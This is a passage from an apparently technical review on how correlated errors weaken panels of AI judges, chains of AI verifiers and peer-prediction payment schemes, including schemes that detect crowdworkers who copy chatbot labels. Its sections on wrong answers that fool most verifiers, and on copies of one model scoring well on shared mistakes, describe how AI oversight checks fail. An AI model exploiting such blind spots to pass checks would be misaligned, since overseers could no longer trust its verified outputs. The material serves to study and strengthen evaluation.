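| Effective votes out of nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Panel's majority correct | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge correct | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent panel correct | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, all nine judges were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, about 68%, would all have been right on roughly 30 items and all wrong on practically none. On 29 of the 51 items, the judges all chose the same wrong label, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong labels. This means 9.1% of their 319 unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli puts the figure for independent judges at about 0.02%.

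Most of the judges added little. Five judges chosen at random already had 1.96 effective votes on average, so the other four together added about 0.2. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone made the panel slightly more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

The simulated panel in the last row shows what the same judges would achieve if their errors were unrelated. For each judge, Kohli counted how often it gave each label when the human majority had chosen a particular one. These counts reflect a judge's habits, such as seeing contradictions where people see none, as well as its accuracy. Kohli counted separately for easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty measured by how much the 100 people disagreed. The simulation then drew nine votes for each item independently at these rates and took the majority, repeating this 10,000 times.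 The simulated majority was right on 94% of the MNLI items, 22 points more than the real one.

### Ambiguous items

Many of the test items have no clear answer. For MNLI and SNLI, Nie and colleagues chose items on which the five original annotators had split three to two. When 100 new annotators labeled each item, their majority disagreed with the old label on 32% of the MNLI items and 25% of the SNLI items. In one item, the first sentence describes a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music. The original majority thought the second sentence followed from the first, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said it did not necessarily follow. On another item, the 100 annotators split evenly between two answers, so a judge that gave either one would have agreed with 50 of them.

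An "error" in this study can therefore mean siding with a large minority. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 36 were in the third of items on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of people had given the panel's answer. Only five were in the third with the least disagreement.

The panel still had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity does not explain the whole result. The correlation was higher on RewardBench, where the result does not depend on a human majority over ambiguous sentences. The low number of effective votes is therefore better supported than the exact count of shared errors on MNLI.

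The instructions do not seem to have pushed every judge in the same direction. People chose between "definitely correct", "definitely incorrect" and neither, while the models received the technical terms "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". Rewording the prompt left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.394, as did reversing the order of the labels.

### Shared difficulty

The 22-point shortfall also depends on how well the simulation accounts for hard items, because uneven difficulty alone can produce a large gap. In the earlier example, nine samples from one model erred independently on each question, yet their majority was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for independent voters of the same average accuracy.

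Kohli found that three levels of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI. Ten levels explained 13.5%. But both calculations measure difficulty by human disagreement, and items that people agree on can still be hard for language models.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, six leading models used as judges had an average error correlation of 0.465 on 400 RewardBench items. Adjusting for how hard small open models found each item left the correlation almost unchanged at 0.467, but adjusting for how hard the other leading models found it lowered the correlation to 0.28. On a set of safety judgments, the second adjustment lowered it from 0.42 to 0.19. Leading models thus share difficulties that weaker models' errors don't reveal, and human disagreement may not reveal them either.

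But when the adjustment measures difficulty by other leading models' mistakes, it can't distinguish a hard item from a blind spot that all these models share.

That study's three newest judges from different companies, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, had a correlation of 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to 1.41 independent votes. Each judge was right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench items, and their majority vote was right on 93.3%. Combining the judges improved accuracy little because each was already good and their remaining errors were largely on the same items.

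Ignoring the correlation can also make a comparison between two chatbots look more certain than it is. If ten judges each compare 100 pairs of replies, an evaluator may treat the verdicts as 1,000 separate observations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that, with ten small open judges and one category of questions, this method produced a significant result in 79% of repeated tests, compared with 52% when each pair of replies was treated as a single observation.

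### How many people is a panel worth?

Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the same three collections, about twice as many as the models. More than 1,600 people worked on each collection, so there was no fixed group of ten to measure. Kohli instead drew ten labels per item at random from the pool of 100, treating annotators as interchangeable. The estimate therefore reflects how correlated the votes of ten strangers would typically be, and votes from ten colleagues with the same training might be more correlated.

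A panel with more effective votes also doesn't necessarily judge better. People who answer carelessly raise the number of effective votes because their errors are unlike anyone else's. The same effect appears with models. On the 400 RewardBench items, five small open models had 2.77 effective votes and a majority accuracy of 70.5%, whereas GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had half as many effective votes and a majority accuracy of 93.3%.

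Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, compared models and people without reducing the human answers to a majority. They had 32 models from ten providers, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, label 1,000 items from each of the same three collections. They then asked how many randomly chosen people it would take to reproduce the split among the 100 annotators as closely as the panel did. If $h_i$ lists the shares of people who chose each label on item $i$, and $\bar p_i$ lists the shares of judges, the answer is

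$$\nu = \frac{\sum_i \left(1-\|h_i\|^2\right)}{\sum_i \|\bar p_i-h_i\|^2}$$

The numerator is the expected squared error from asking one person per item, and the denominator is the panel's squared error. If people split 60%, 30% and 10%, one person's answer has an expected squared error of 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01) = 0.54, and the average of two people's answers has half that, 0.27.

By this measure, the 32 judges were worth 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. Adding any number of similar judges would raise these figures to no more than about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. A different measure, of how varied the judges' departures from the human answers were, gave 4.2 to 6.5. By Kohli's definition, the judges had between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The number depends heavily on the definition, but it is far below 32 under all three.

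### Model families and written reasoning

Judges from the same family made only slightly more similar errors than judges from different families. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation on MNLI was about 0.44 for both the OpenAI pair and the Llama pair, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different families. Two same-family pairs are weak evidence about families in general, and the difference was larger on RewardBench, at 0.11. But the three most similar pairs on MNLI each combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among the newer judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, the correlation was 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models and 0.42 for leading models from different companies.

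That study also included two fine-tunes of one small Qwen model, trained in the same way but with different random numbers. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with 0.24 between different models in the panel. Adding the second fine-tune increased the effective number of votes by 0.11.

Asking judges to write out their reasoning made their errors more alike. On MNLI, the correlation in Kohli's panel rose from 0.391 to 0.456, and the majority's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Fortuna and Bertalanič found less correlation in two models that reasoned first, but they compared repeated answers from the same model. Reasoning can make one model's answers vary more and still lead different models to the same conclusion. It may also have led the judges to read the sentences more strictly than the human annotators, who gave half of their MNLI answers in about 13 seconds or less, according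 to Nie and colleagues.

### Weighting the judges

Counting votes equally ignores differences in the judges' skill, so Kohli tried three other ways of combining votes. The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979, can be used without knowing the correct answers. It starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's, and uses them to estimate how often each judge confuses one label with another. It then recalculates the labels, giving more weight to judges who appear reliable, and repeats both steps until the labels stop changing. Like the methods of Ai and colleagues, it can rate judges as reliable when they share the same error.

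It lowered accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 70.7% and raised it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 89.5%. That gain closed 11% of the gap to the simulated independent panel, the best result of any method that worked consistently. Weighting each vote by the judge's accuracy on other items brought MNLI accuracy to 72.2% and left accuracy elsewhere unchanged. The judges' accuracies on MNLI ranged only from 64% to 72%, so their weights were nearly equal.

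The third method gave less weight to judges whose errors tended to coincide. It closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can make up for the missing independence is too strong, because giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting scheme. On SNLI, the best judge was right 84.2% of the time, which closes nearly half the gap between the panel and the simulation. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, the best judge closes between a third and two fifths of the gap. Finding that judge requires some items with known answers, as Kohli notes, but so does weighting by accuracy. Choosing and scoring the best judge on the same items somewhat overstates its accuracy, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points over the panel on SNLI.

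Choosing the members carefully may help too. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced up to two members. The best swaps raised the majority's accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 points, usually because a slightly weaker judge replaced a strong one whose answers duplicated the others'. Li and colleagues scored the panels on the same items they had used to choose them, so the gains would probably be smaller on new items.

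### Credit for a shared mistake

When a judge has no reference answer, it will tend to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues examined this with the Helm leaderboard, treating one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. The resulting grade differs from the true accuracy by

$$P(\text{both wrong, same answer}) - P(\text{model right, judge wrong})$$

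The first term is undeserved credit the model gets for making the same mistake as the judge, and the second is credit it loses for knowing something the judge doesn't. The table gives invented examples for a judge that is right 80% of the time. The rates in the third column are Helm's average and the rate for the two related Llama models.

| Model graded | Both wrong | Same answer when both wrong | True accuracy | Grade |
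|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker, unrelated | 15% | 60% | 60% | 64% |
| Weaker, close relative | 15% | 97% | 60% | 70% |
| Stronger, unrelated | 8% | 60% | 90% | 83% |

Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as the judge and found that judges overrated weaker models, especially related ones, and underrated stronger ones. A developer who grades new models with an older one may therefore underestimate progress. A judge that reads the answer might still notice an error it would have made itself, so the answer-key experiment probably overstates the effect for judges that check the work carefully.

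Judges can favour their own answers for other reasons. In one of the tests that Verga and colleagues ran, each model's grade was most inflated when it graded itself, even though the judges had reference answers. A bias towards its own style could explain this. A panel reduces this kind of bias, because each judge favours a different model and the others outvote it or dilute its score, but it can't reduce the effect of a mistake that most of its members share.

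### Chains of verifiers

Some systems place judges in a chain and release a model's answer only if every judge accepts it. If the judges err independently and each accepts 30% of wrong answers, a chain of five lets through about 0.2% of them.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, worked out what happens when some wrong answers are more convincing than others. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a check accepts a particular wrong answer, and let $p_0$ be the share of answers that are right before any checks. If the checks never reject a right answer, the share of right answers among those that pass $k$ checks is

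$$r_k = \frac{p_0}{p_0+(1-p_0)\,E[\alpha^k]}$$

where $E$ is the average over wrong answers. Under independence, $E[\alpha^k]$ would be the average of $\alpha$ raised to the power $k$. When $\alpha$ varies, it shrinks more slowly, because the wrong answers that pass the first check are mostly those that are good at fooling checks. The second check therefore faces a harder set of errors than the first did.

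The table starts with 100 right and 100 wrong answers and shows how many wrong ones remain. In all three cases the first check removes 70. The middle column uses Han's example, in which two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The last column is an added illustration in which ten wrong answers pass every check and the other 90 pass each check with probability 2/9.

| Checks | Independent | Correlation of 0.3 | Ten undetectable errors |
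|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 9.5 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 10 | 0.0006 | 1.8 | 10 |

An operator who assumed independence would expect 99.8% of the released answers to be right after five checks. In Han's example, the figure is 95.3%. With ten undetectable errors, it cannot exceed 91%, however long the chain. A single check cannot distinguish the three cases, because its results are the same in each.

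When checks also reject some right answers, adding more checks can eventually make the results worse. In another of Han's examples, a check accepts an average of 67% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, but the answers that almost always pass are more often wrong than right. The share of released answers that are right rises from 50% to 79% after five checks, then falls to 62% after twenty.

These figures come from theory and simulated data, and Han chose the correlation of 0.3 instead of measuring it. Asking a checker twice about each of many known wrong answers is enough to estimate the correlation. Finding undetectable errors takes far more repetition, because with only five verdicts it is hard to tell an error that always passes from one that passes 97% of the time.

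In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight AI judges. If each judge had independently accepted half of the wrong answers, only 14% would have fooled that many. Requiring all eight judges to accept an answer would still stop those that fooled only six or seven, so the result doesn't show that a third of the errors are undetectable.

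According to Iyengar, when there are many candidate answers to choose from, polling more judges about each one also makes the accepted answers less reliable if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. Suppose half of the candidates are right, and a single judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are right. If a majority of several judges accepts all the right answers but 35% of the wrong ones, the share falls to 74%. The real judges met this condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

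## Paying human workers for agreement when they consult the same model

Developers who want to know what people think have to ask people rather than AI judges. Requesters, the companies and researchers who post small paid tasks online, ask workers which of two chatbot replies is better or whether a comment is offensive, and use the answers to train and test AI systems. But workers who earn a fixed sum per item can save time by asking a chatbot and passing on its answer. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) that as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used language models for a task that involved summarising texts. Summarising takes more effort than clicking a label, so the rate for labelling may have been lower at the time, but chatbots have since become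 better and more widely used.

Requesters who don't know the right answers can't pay workers for being correct. The usual proposal in that case is peer prediction, which scores each worker by how their answers relate to other workers' answers.

### Scoring reports without an answer key

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) gave peer prediction its name, and it starts from a problem with paying people when their reports match. Suppose a product is equally likely to be good or bad. Buyers have a good experience 85% of the time if it is good and 45% of the time if it is bad. After a bad experience, a buyer should conclude that the product is probably bad, but the next buyer still has a 54% chance of a good experience. A buyer paid for matching the next buyer's honest report would therefore expect to earn more by reporting a good experience.

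Miller and colleagues solve this by turning each report into a forecast of another buyer's report. After a bad report, the system forecasts a good one from the other buyer with probability 0.54, and after a good report with probability 0.71. It then pays for the forecast's accuracy using a *proper scoring rule*, under which forecasters expect the best score if they state their true probabilities. One such rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the other buyer's actual report. A buyer who had a bad experience then expects 0.54 ln 0.54 + 0.46 ln 0.46 = −0.69 from an honest report, and 0.54 ln 0.71 + 0.46 ln 0.29 = −0.75 from a false one.

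Honest reporting is therefore an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. But there are other equilibria, including one in which all buyers report good experiences regardless of what happened. Each buyer then scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, which is better than the honest average of −0.63. The system also needs all these probabilities in advance.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) avoids the need for advance knowledge by asking people to predict other people's answers as well as give their own. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the respondents predicted, so people have no reason to hide a minority view. Prelec and two colleagues later developed the surprisingly popular rule, which uses the same comparison to choose an answer.

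Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) dealt with the problem of everyone giving the same answer, at least for yes-or-no tasks. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extended their rule to tasks with more possible answers. Each worker does several tasks. Two workers gain a point if they match on a task that both have done, and lose a point if the first worker's answer to a second task matches the other worker's answer to a third. The expected payment per shared task is

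$$P(\text{match on the same task}) - P(\text{match on different tasks})$$

Two workers who always answer "yes" match everywhere and earn 1 − 1 = 0.

Grades complicate this, because someone who would give an essay 2 out of 5 also expects more 1s and 3s than usual from other graders, so students could earn more by reporting neighbouring grades as the same grade. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments from online courses. They found that the condition that makes honesty the best-paid strategy under the simple rule held for only about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more. Their *correlated agreement* rule therefore counts two answers as a match if they occur together on the same task more often than by chance. For ordinary yes-or-no tasks, this is the same as the simple rule.

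Simple matching can also go wrong because workers' impressions are finer than a yes or no. In an example from *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025), a requester sets a slightly demanding standard for calling an essay good. A grader whose impression is just above the standard sees only a 48% chance that another grader's is too, and so reports "bad" to have a better chance of matching. This raises the standard in practice, so graders just above the new standard do the same, and eventually nobody reports "good". Subtracting chance agreement can prevent this collapse, but the graders often end up at a standard that the requester did not choose.

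### Two workers and one chatbot

These improvements don't help if workers can all copy from the same source. Suppose two workers label comments as offensive or not. Half the comments are offensive, and a worker who reads carefully is right 80% of the time, independently of the other. Two careful readers give a comment the same label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Their labels for two different comments match half the time. But both workers can paste the comments into the same chatbot, which always gives the same comment the same label and calls half the comments offensive.

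| What both workers do | Match on same comment | Match on different comments | Payment after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Always answer "offensive" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy the chatbot | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Workers who copy a chatbot's labels earn more than workers who read the comments, both under simple matching (1 against 0.68) and after the subtraction (0.50 against 0.18). The subtraction removes the reward for always giving the same answer, because such answers also match on unrelated comments. A chatbot's labels vary from comment to comment, so two copiers match every time on the same comment but only half the time on different ones. The difference is 0.50, which is the most anyone can earn on yes-or-no tasks under this rule.

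Two copiers earn the same amount however accurate the chatbot is. If it tossed a coin for each comment but gave both workers the same result, they would still get 0.50. Larger payments can cover the cost of effort, as Miller and colleagues point out, but they also increase the advantage of copying. Doubling every payment here would add 0.18 to the reward for reading and 0.50 to the reward for copying. Copiers also score higher under their logarithmic rule in this example, averaging −0.39 compared with −0.63 for careful readers.

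A worker can earn more by copying the chatbot even when the other worker reads the comments carefully. If the chatbot is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the other worker's, the copier agrees with the careful reader on 74% of comments and earns 0.24, compared with 0.18 for reading.

Copying earns little only if the chatbot's labels hardly vary. If it labelled 1% of the comments offensive, two copiers would earn 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.02. Shnayder and colleagues generalise this condition. In their version, workers have no incentive to abandon honesty if careful answers agree often enough, and vary enough, to earn more than any alternative the workers could coordinate on. Their examples of alternatives include basing answers on the colour of a picture's top-left pixel or the number of kittens in it.

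### Cheap signals and spot checks

A label that everyone can get from the same chatbot is a *cheap signal*, information that all reporters can get without effort and coordinate on, whether or not it is true. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied this problem before chatbots were common, in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*. They had in mind students grading one another's essays, who can read an essay closely or glance at its length, formatting and grammar. In their basic model, glancing takes no effort, gives all students the same impression and reveals nothing about quality.

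Their theorem covers payment rules that work for any group of three or more people and don't require knowing in advance how likely people are to agree. This includes simple matching, the multi-task rules and several successors of Prelec's method. It excludes the rule of Miller and colleagues, which requires knowing those probabilities, and Prelec's original method, which guarantees an honest equilibrium only with infinitely many respondents. For every rule covered, there are situations in which all the reporters are better off using a signal that takes little effort to get than working honestly.

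To prove this, suppose that careful grades and first impressions follow the same statistical pattern, so that each mark is equally common and students agree equally often in both cases. A rule that uses only the reports must pay the same for both. Careful grading takes more effort, so every student prefers to glance.

The theorem shows that such situations exist, but not how common they are. If first impressions agreed much less than careful grades, honest grading could still pay best. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Gao and colleagues cite several in which participants reported honestly and one in which they colluded on uninformative answers. Chatbot labels are close to the worst case, because workers who copy them can agree perfectly.

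Gao and colleagues therefore turn to *spot checks*, in which a trusted person such as a teaching assistant grades a random share of the essays. On those essays, a student's reward depends on agreement with the trusted grade. For essays that nobody checks, the teacher can either use peer prediction or give every student the same fixed reward. Gao and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the fixed reward never needs more checks than any peer-prediction rule they knew of in the class of rules they studied, even though peer prediction adds information from other students. The fixed reward also gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes honest grading the best choice whatever the other students do.

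The two workers show how large the difference can be. Suppose that reading a comment costs effort worth 0.02 points and that the chatbot is right 60% of the time. A check pays 1 for a correct label, minus the 0.5 that a worker could expect by chance, so it is worth 0.3 on average to a careful reader and 0.1 to a copier. With a fixed payment for unchecked labels, reading is worthwhile if the requester checks a share $p$ of the labels such that

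$$0.3p - 0.02 \ge 0.1p$$

which means at least 10%. If the multi-task rule sets the payment for unchecked labels, two careful readers do at least as well as two copiers only if

$$0.3p + 0.18(1-p) - 0.02 \ge 0.1p + 0.5(1-p)$$

The requester then has to check at least 65% of the labels. Peer prediction makes this worse because it pays copiers for agreeing with each other whenever there is no check, and the checks have to offset those payments.

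Gao and colleagues count only the number of checks and treat rewards as free. That assumption suits grades and points better than wages. Two of them had already used spot checks with fixed rewards for peer grading in a large class over three years, and they report that the system worked well.

Spot checks reward accuracy but not independence. If the chatbot is right 85% of the time and careful readers are right 80% of the time, workers who copy the chatbot do better on the checks. But a majority vote of three careful readers is right 89.6% of the time if their errors are independent, while a majority vote of three copiers is still right only 85% of the time. If the requester wants people's preferences, there may be no trusted answer to check against.

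### Paying for information beyond the cheap signal

Another approach is to pay only for agreement that a low-effort signal can't explain. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) assumes that people who know more can predict what people who know less will say. For example, someone who knows that Maine is the US state closest to Africa can also predict that most people will guess Florida. Kong and Schoenebeck therefore let people report the superficial answer alongside their own.

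The payment depends on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one person's reports reduces uncertainty about another's. In the main example, graders can note an essay's length, judge its writing style or, with the most effort, assess its quality. Style and quality are both good or both bad in 80% of essays. If the teacher paid for all the mutual information between two graders' reports, a grader who stopped at style would earn 0.919 and one who also assessed quality would earn 0.9305, only about 1% more.

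Kong and Schoenebeck instead pay separately for the information about quality that remains among essays of the same length and style. This information measures 0.0115 for the careful grader and 0.0041 for the one who stopped at style, so careful work now earns nearly three times as much. But these amounts are so small that, in the example, the payment must give this information a weight of about 424 to cover the cost of careful grading, compared with 0.56 for the information about style. At that weight, small errors in estimating the information would change the payments considerably.

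### Conditioning on the requester's own model

If workers can get an answer with little effort by asking a chatbot, the requester can get that answer without asking the workers. In Zhang and colleagues' method, the requester has a language model label the tasks, then applies the correlated agreement rule separately within each group of tasks that got the same label. When the task is to label comments, two workers gain a point if their labels match on the same comment and lose a point if their labels match on two different comments that the requester's model labeled the same.

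Among the comments that the chatbot in the example calls offensive, two copiers answer "offensive" every time, so they always match, on the same comment and on different ones, and earn 1 − 1 = 0. A copier whose peer reads carefully also earns zero. Two careful readers tend to disagree with the chatbot on the same comments. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, each reader calls 68% of these comments offensive. They match on 68% of shared comments and on 0.68² + 0.32², or 56.5%, of different ones, so they earn 0.68 − 0.565 = 0.115.

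This reward shrinks as the chatbot improves, falling to 0.034 if the chatbot is right 95% of the time and to zero if it is always right. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for tasks where human judgment is the standard, such as personal preferences, and warn that it could reward the wrong kind of agreement if models become much better than people.

They prove two guarantees. The stronger one covers every kind of cheating, but it requires the requester's label to account for almost everything that the workers' copied labels have in common with each other and with the truth. The weaker one covers workers who copy or guess on some or all tasks and answer honestly on the rest. It requires that, among tasks with the same label from the requester, the labels of two careful workers are more closely associated than those of two copiers, or of a copier and a careful worker.

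The weaker guarantee doesn't cover workers who combine their own label with the chatbot's, for example by answering "offensive" if either label is "offensive". Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, but it seems natural for a worker to do something similar by reading every comment and using a chatbot to settle the doubtful cases.

They checked the assumptions on two collections of human labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether 3,459 comments on political news were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, Prolific workers had made 10,461 comparisons between two chatbot replies. Five language models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then each labelled the same items three times. The table shows how much association remained between two sets of labels after conditioning on a separate set from GPT-4. The measure is twice the payment, so the careful readers in the example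 would score 0.23.

| Labels compared | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Two sets from GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The stronger guarantee does not apply here, because GPT-4's labels remain associated with each other. They are less associated than people's labels for the comments, as the weaker guarantee requires, but slightly more associated for preferences, which is the only exception among the models and tasks in the study.

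Random sampling could explain much of what remains. Suppose the chatbot in the example gives its modal answer for a comment 90% of the time and the other label 10% of the time, and its individual labels are still right 80% of the time. When the requester draws the less common label, two copiers will usually both draw the modal one. Under these assumptions, copying earns 0.115, the same as careful reading. A requester could reduce the reward for copying by labelling each item several times with the chatbot and conditioning on the modal answer.

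### Detecting copiers

The human data don't show who cheated, so Zhang and colleagues simulated cheating. They treated the original workers as honest and replaced up to 20% of them with simulated workers who copied a model's labels. They replaced up to another 20% with random guessers, and up to another 20% with workers who nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen honest worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater when the copiers used GPT-4. Scores unrelated to cheating would give 50%.

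| Score | Hateful | Offensive | Toxic | Preferred reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | 66% | 80% | 60% | 65% |
| Correlated agreement | 84% | 92% | 89% | 70% |
| Correlated agreement, conditioned on GPT-4 | 85% | 94% | 91% | 85% |

Conditioning added one or two points on the comments and 15 on the preferences. When the copiers used a small Mistral model, conditioning added 9 to 12 points on the comments. It also made bad results rarer. In each rule's worst tenth of preference trials, the unconditioned rule scored at most 43%, which means it ranked cheaters above honest workers more often than not, while the conditioned rule scored at most 77%. Labels for half of the items were enough to beat the unconditioned rule in nearly every case, so the requester doesn't have to label everything.

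The conditioned score was not always the best method. On preferences, when the copiers used GPT-3.5, it separated honest workers from cheaters 91% of the time, compared with 96% for the Dawid–Skene method, which some researchers also use to weight AI judges. Zhang and colleagues note that older methods work well when copiers are few or use many different models, because the copiers' labels stand out from everyone else's.

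Two sets of GPT-4 preference labels were more closely associated than two people's. But copiers made up at most a fifth of the simulated workers, so they were scored mostly against people, whose labels had less in common with theirs. If most of the workers copied GPT-4, the copiers would probably score higher than the honest workers. The evidence therefore supports using the method to find a minority of copiers more than using it to pay a crowd in which everyone has access to the same chatbot. Paid workers might also change their behavior in response to their scores, which the simulated cheaters didn't do.

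### Workers who use a different model from the requester

The method works much less well if the requester conditions on the wrong model. Suppose both workers copy a chatbot that the requester doesn't have. The chatbot and the requester's model are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, so they give the same label to 68% of the comments. Copying then earns 1 − 0.565 = 0.435, almost as much as without conditioning, while careful reading still earns 0.115.

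Similarity between models weakens a vote, but it helps the requester here because similar models give more of the same labels. In this example, though, copying would pay less than reading only if the two models agreed on more than about 94% of the comments.

Zhang and colleagues found the same weakness in their data. When the copied labels and the requester's labels came from different models, the copied labels were often still much more closely associated with people's labels than random answers were. They propose scoring each worker once for each model the requester has and keeping the lowest score. An honest worker should score reasonably well every time, while a copier should score badly when the requester conditions on the model the copier used. This worked well in simulations where each copier chose between two models at random, but the requester had both models.

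The detection tests did not include a crowd that shares one model the requester lacks. Requesters can buy access to any popular chatbot, so they can probably get most of the models workers use. They will find it harder to keep up with new versions, or to guess how workers phrase their prompts and whether their chatbot searches the web. Any of these differences could change the labels enough to make copying pay again.

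## Peer prediction between copies of a language model

Developers have the same problem as requesters when they train or compare language models on questions whose answers they can't check. A weaker model asked to grade a stronger one may give high grades to convincing falsehoods. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction instead. Their weak model only predicts what one model will answer, with and without seeing another model's answer. In many of their experiments, the answering models were copies of one model with different instructions, so the results are also relevant to reporters that share a base model.

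### Source, target and expert

Each round involves two *participants*, the models that answer the question. One is the *source*, whose answer earns the score, and the other is the *target*. A third model, the *expert*, estimates how likely the target's actual answer was, once without the source's answer and once with it. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers, the source's score is

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

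The score is positive if seeing the source's answer raised the probability the expert assigned to the target's answer. Participants take turns as source and target, and each one's final score is its average score as a source.

The answers are full written solutions, typically 300 to 1,000 words long. The software shows the expert three earlier questions with both participants' answers, then the new question with the source's answer. It records the probability the expert assigns to the target's exact text, then repeats the process without any of the source's answers for comparison.

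In a simplified example, two participants judge whether statements are true. Half the statements are true, and each participant is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, so their answers match 68% of the time. The expert knows this but can't judge the statements, so it starts by giving either answer a 50% chance. The source scores ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 for a match and ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45 for a mismatch, which averages 0.68 × 0.31 − 0.32 × 0.45, or about 0.07.

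| What the participants do | Answers that match | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Both report honestly | 68% | 0.07 |
| The source reverses its answers, the target is honest | 32% | −0.21 |
| Both reverse their answers | 68% | 0.07 |
| Both always answer "true" | 100% | 0 |
| Both honestly report beliefs that are always identical | 100% | 0.69 |

In the second row, the expert still expects the source to be honest. In the last two rows, the expert has learned how the participants behave. Always answering "true" earns nothing because the expert can predict that answer without help. Two copies with identical beliefs earn about ten times as much as two independent participants, no matter how often those beliefs are wrong.

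### The two theorems

The first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, meaning they agree in advance on how likely every combination of answers is. Each participant has a personal answer, which it can report unchanged or alter. With a shared prior, answering and predicting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payment.

The proof uses mutual information, which Kong and Schoenebeck also use to set payments. If everyone is honest, the source's average score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's. By the data-processing inequality, a participant can't increase this quantity by altering its answer without learning anything new. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026) builds on the same inequality to compare measures of text quality. The inequality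 still allows ties, so two participants who both reverse every answer score as well as two honest ones, because reversing answers destroys no information.

The second theorem drops the shared prior. It assumes instead that the priors of $n$ participants and $m$ experts are independent draws from one distribution. With probability $1-\delta$, no one can then gain more than $\epsilon$ by being the only one to stop reporting honestly, provided that $n$ and $m$ are both at least

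$$16\,c\,\log\left(c+\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right), \qquad \text{where } c=\frac{I_0+L_0}{\epsilon}$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, $I_0$ limits how much one participant's answer can change the probability of another's, and $L_0$ limits how far two priors can differ. Both limits are logarithms of probability ratios. The theorem also requires averaging the experts' probabilities before taking logarithms.

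Qiu and colleagues mention that one way to meet these limits is to use a four-option question on which everyone gives every option at least a 1% chance. Both constants are then at most about 4.6. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires about 7,600 participants and as many experts, whereas the training experiment had four participants and one expert. Smaller groups may work, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the guarantee is loose, because an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 is more than an honest participant earns in the first row of the table.

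Copies of one model fit the first theorem better than the second. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, note that samples from one model automatically share a prior. The second theorem needs a large, varied pool, but a thousand copies of one model count as only one draw from the distribution of priors.

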